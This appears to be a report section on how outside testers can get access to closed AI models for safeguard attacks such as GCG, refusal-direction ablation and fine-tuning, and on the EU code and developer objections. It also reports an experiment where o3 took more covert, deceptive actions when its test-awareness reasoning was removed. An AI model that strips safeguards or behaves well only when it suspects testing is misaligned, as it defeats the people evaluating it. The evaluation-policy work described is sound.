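Testers should therefore treat an agent's successes and failures differently. A successful attack is easy to check by rerunning it from typed text and reading the replies. If an agent finds nothing, someone who knows the method has to check whether the attack broke an undefended copy, whether its loss was still falling, and whether a different objective would have worked. Without those checks, a week of automated searching may be no better evidence that the safeguard holds than one badly tuned run.

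## How testers can be given the access these attacks need

Most of these attacks take little compute, so the main obstacle to running them on a closed model is getting the developer's permission. How much access a tester needs depends on the attack.

### What each attack needs from the model

The table lists the operations that somebody has to run on the model for each attack, apart from sending requests and reading replies. Attacks with only dashes need only text requests and replies.

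| Attack | Output probabilities | Gradients | Reading activations | Writing activations | Editing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts, templates, automated rewriting | – | – | – | – | – |
| Suffixes copied from an open model | – | – | – | – | – |
| Searches guided by token probabilities, such as BEAST | yes | – | – | – | – |
| GCG | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Embedding attack | – | yes | – | embeddings only | – |
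| Optimised latent perturbation | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| Steering | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Refusal-direction ablation | – | – | yes | either this | or this |
| Fine-tuning | – | yes | – | – | yes |

The tester doesn't need to see every number these operations produce. For example, a developer could run a whole GCG search on its own computers and return only the finished suffix and the model's replies.

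Casper and colleagues made a similar table for audits in general. It lists gradient attacks, latent attacks and fine-tuning as possible with de facto white-box access, which lets testers do anything with the model except copy its weights.

### Testing without a copy of the weights

A research interface is a programming interface with functions that the public version lacks. The tester might ask it to add a vector at layer 10 or return the gradient of a loss, and the developer's servers do the computation. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 already worked this way for one operation, fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also describe a version in which testers get complete access to a mock model, write their tests on it, and then submit them to run on the real one.

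Testers using an interface can run only the attacks that the developer has built functions for. That can be a serious limit, because testers often have to adapt an attack to the defence. Geisler and colleagues, for example, replaced GCG's loss to attack circuit breakers, which they could not have done through an interface that offered only gradients of the standard loss.

The interface stops testers from copying the weights directly, but they may be able to work out some of them. For example, if it returns an activation of 0.5 and shows that multiplying this activation by a weight gives 1.0, the weight must be 2. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a model. Sharing a small subset of weights is unlikely to do much harm, while sharing products of this kind might. They suggest a process in which developers can object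 to particular requests and someone else settles the dispute.

A secure room at the developer's premises gives testers more freedom. They work on the developer's machines with full use of the weights, so they can run and modify every attack in the table, but they can't take the weights away. On-site inspection is routine in other fields. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. The arrangement protects the weights better than an interface does, but it requires travel and supervision. It protects other secrets less well, because testers remember what they have seen. Confidentiality agreements help, but Casper and colleagues doubt that a developer could enforce them on visitors as firmly as on its own staff without outside legal backing.

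Both arrangements let the developer watch the test. A developer that sees the attacks can train its next model to resist those attacks, and later tests will then make the model look safer than it is. Confidential computing addresses both this problem and the theft of weights. It uses a secure enclave, where the chip encrypts everything in memory with keys that the machine's owner cannot read. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, so each party can check the software before sending anything in.

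In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model. They put the model and private test prompts into one enclave, ran the test, and sent out only aggregate scores. This kept the prompts hidden from Google and the weights hidden from the evaluators. Either party could also hide parts of its code if those parts called only approved functions, which cannot send data out.

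The protection holds unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the secrecy of the prompts depended mainly on the manufacturers and on the software that both parties had checked. An earlier pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute was much smaller and used the old GPT-2 model and five rows of test data.

An enclave could in principle also run attack code, which would allow every attack in the table, but the Gemini pilot only ran prompts. Its rule of releasing only aggregate scores would also hamper an attack test, because testers need the model's replies and the loss curve to check an attack.

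*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a "de facto glass-box" design to fill this gap. The weights sit in confidential hardware, and a standard interface gives testers signals from inside the model without revealing the weights. A further layer controls what leaves, to limit how much of the model anyone could extract. If that layer let out 10 megabytes per test, it would take 1,400 tests to carry out about 14 gigabytes, the size of a model with 7 billion weights. A limit on volume does less to protect a secret that fits in a few words, such as a detail of the architecture.

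The proposal describes the confidential hardware as ready for production, but somebody still has to build and test the interface for evaluators. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise reports a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

### The access that outside testers get

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most third-party evaluations have only black-box access. They are also often short. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each including everything in the one before, and match them to three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

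| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training and with filters switched off; the model's written reasoning | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data, output probabilities, the filters' responses | Settings used in deployment, details of the developer's own evaluations | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
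| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a loss of the tester's choosing, the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

AL1 allows the text attacks, and AL2 adds fine-tuning and searches guided by probabilities. GCG, embedding attacks, latent perturbations and ablation require AL3. AL2 may give testers most of what they need to estimate how much harm a jailbroken model could do, since fine-tuning nearly always did at least as well as text attacks in Che and colleagues' experiments. Testers need AL3 to find out whether a defence merely masks its gradients.

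Charnock and colleagues assign the standards largely by precedent. They place fine-tuning and output probabilities at the state of the art because developers have already offered them to some outsiders. They place white-box access beyond it because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model. They acknowledge that they relied on public information, that the code is open to interpretation, and that meeting a standard may not be enough to comply.

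No developer has been publicly named as letting outside testers use activations or gradients on an unreleased model, though confidential arrangements may exist. Trask and colleagues write that some evaluators receive weights for work such as probing activations, but they name none and say that such access tends to go to people close to the developer, such as its employees. In the closest documented cases, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK institute and its American counterpart classifier scores, several versions of their filters and details of how their safeguards work.

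### What the EU code asks for

Following the code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is most specific about access to models already on the market. Measure 3.5 requires companies that sign the code to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may provide this through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. The measure does not mention activations or gradients. It exempts models that are similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe.

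Under the same measure, companies may not train on the test prompts without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

For tests before release, the relevant text is in Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, and readers disagree about what it requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two together and reads them as requiring adequate access for external evaluators, for example to activations, gradients and versions with the fewest safeguards. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reads the clause about activations and gradients as covering a company's in-house evaluators. Measure 7.3 of the code supports Apollo's reading, because it refers to "internal model evaluation teams (pursuant to Appendix 3.4)" and links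 external evaluators to Appendix 3.5. Appendix 3.5 still requires outside evaluation in most cases, so the dispute is about how deep the outside evaluators' access must be.

Much also depends on the meaning of "state of the art", which the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. Gradient and latent attacks already qualify if that means what researchers can do with open models, but not if it means what developers have offered to outsiders, as Charnock and colleagues assume. Under the second reading, companies can keep the standard low by offering little access. The code does require each company's report on its model to describe the access it gave to external evaluators, so the regulator can at least see what the company chose to offer.

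### The call for deeper access

Apollo Research published its argument with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in May 2026. The argument is based on evaluation awareness, because a tester who can only send messages can't tell how much of a model's good behaviour depends on the model recognising that it is being tested.

Apollo and OpenAI tested how o3's speculation that it was being tested affected its behaviour by editing its written reasoning. Removing passages that contained this speculation raised o3's rate of covert actions, a measure of deceptive behaviour, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers with ordinary black-box access cannot make either edit.

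Apollo Research asks for three changes:

- Outside evaluators should get at least the model's raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations.
- If a developer steers its model to suppress evaluation awareness, outsiders should be able to do the same through an interface.
- Outsiders should get access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

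The list does not include gradients, so it would not by itself permit GCG, embedding attacks or optimised latent perturbations. The third request could fill that gap, but only where the developer's own testers had run such attacks. Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers and would benefit from deeper access, though its argument can be judged on the published experiments.

### The developers' objections

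Developers worry most about theft. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that gradients and activations could help a tester recover parts of a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the risks of each kind of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They rated reading a model's internals as high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. They considered permission to change the internals the riskiest overall, because somebody could plant a backdoor or strip out safeguards. Ordinary queries were among the least risky, although they still rated as high-risk for jailbreaks.

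These ratings are expert judgements based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues do cite one leak that followed research access. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network.

That case is a reason not to hand out copies, and none of the three arrangements involves doing so. The danger from changing a model also depends on whether the change lasts. If testers fine-tune or ablate a temporary copy that the developer then deletes, any backdoor disappears with it and no customer uses the altered model. Hurel and colleagues recommend isolated fine-tuning of this kind, along with session logs, login details that expire automatically, and environments that block exports.

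Trade secrets are harder to protect, because a secret may be an idea that a person can remember and use elsewhere. Output probabilities alone can reveal the length of a model's activation vectors, and an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass know-how between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, since developers regularly hire from one another. Financial auditors handle the same problem with confidentiality clauses, training and rules on conflicts of interest.

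Another objection is that such access is unnecessary. In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The experience with circuit breakers and TAR also counts against it, because in both cases researchers who had the weights found weaknesses that the developers' own tests had missed.

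The replies to the objection about staff time are weaker. Company staff have to build the interface, supervise visitors and answer questions, often in the weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and shared standards that remove the need to negotiate each test from scratch. Both would help, but the company would still have to supply the engineers. Enclaves add work because, in their current form, all parties have to be online at once. A company may also change the model during a 20-day test, so that the testers' results describe a version it never releases.

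Testers need more time to use deeper access, so access to gradients for a single week is of little use. Developers can shorten the work by sharing their code and settings, since fine-tuning settings may take weeks or months to get right. Developers decide how much access and support to offer, and Casper and colleagues argue that without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to offer less.
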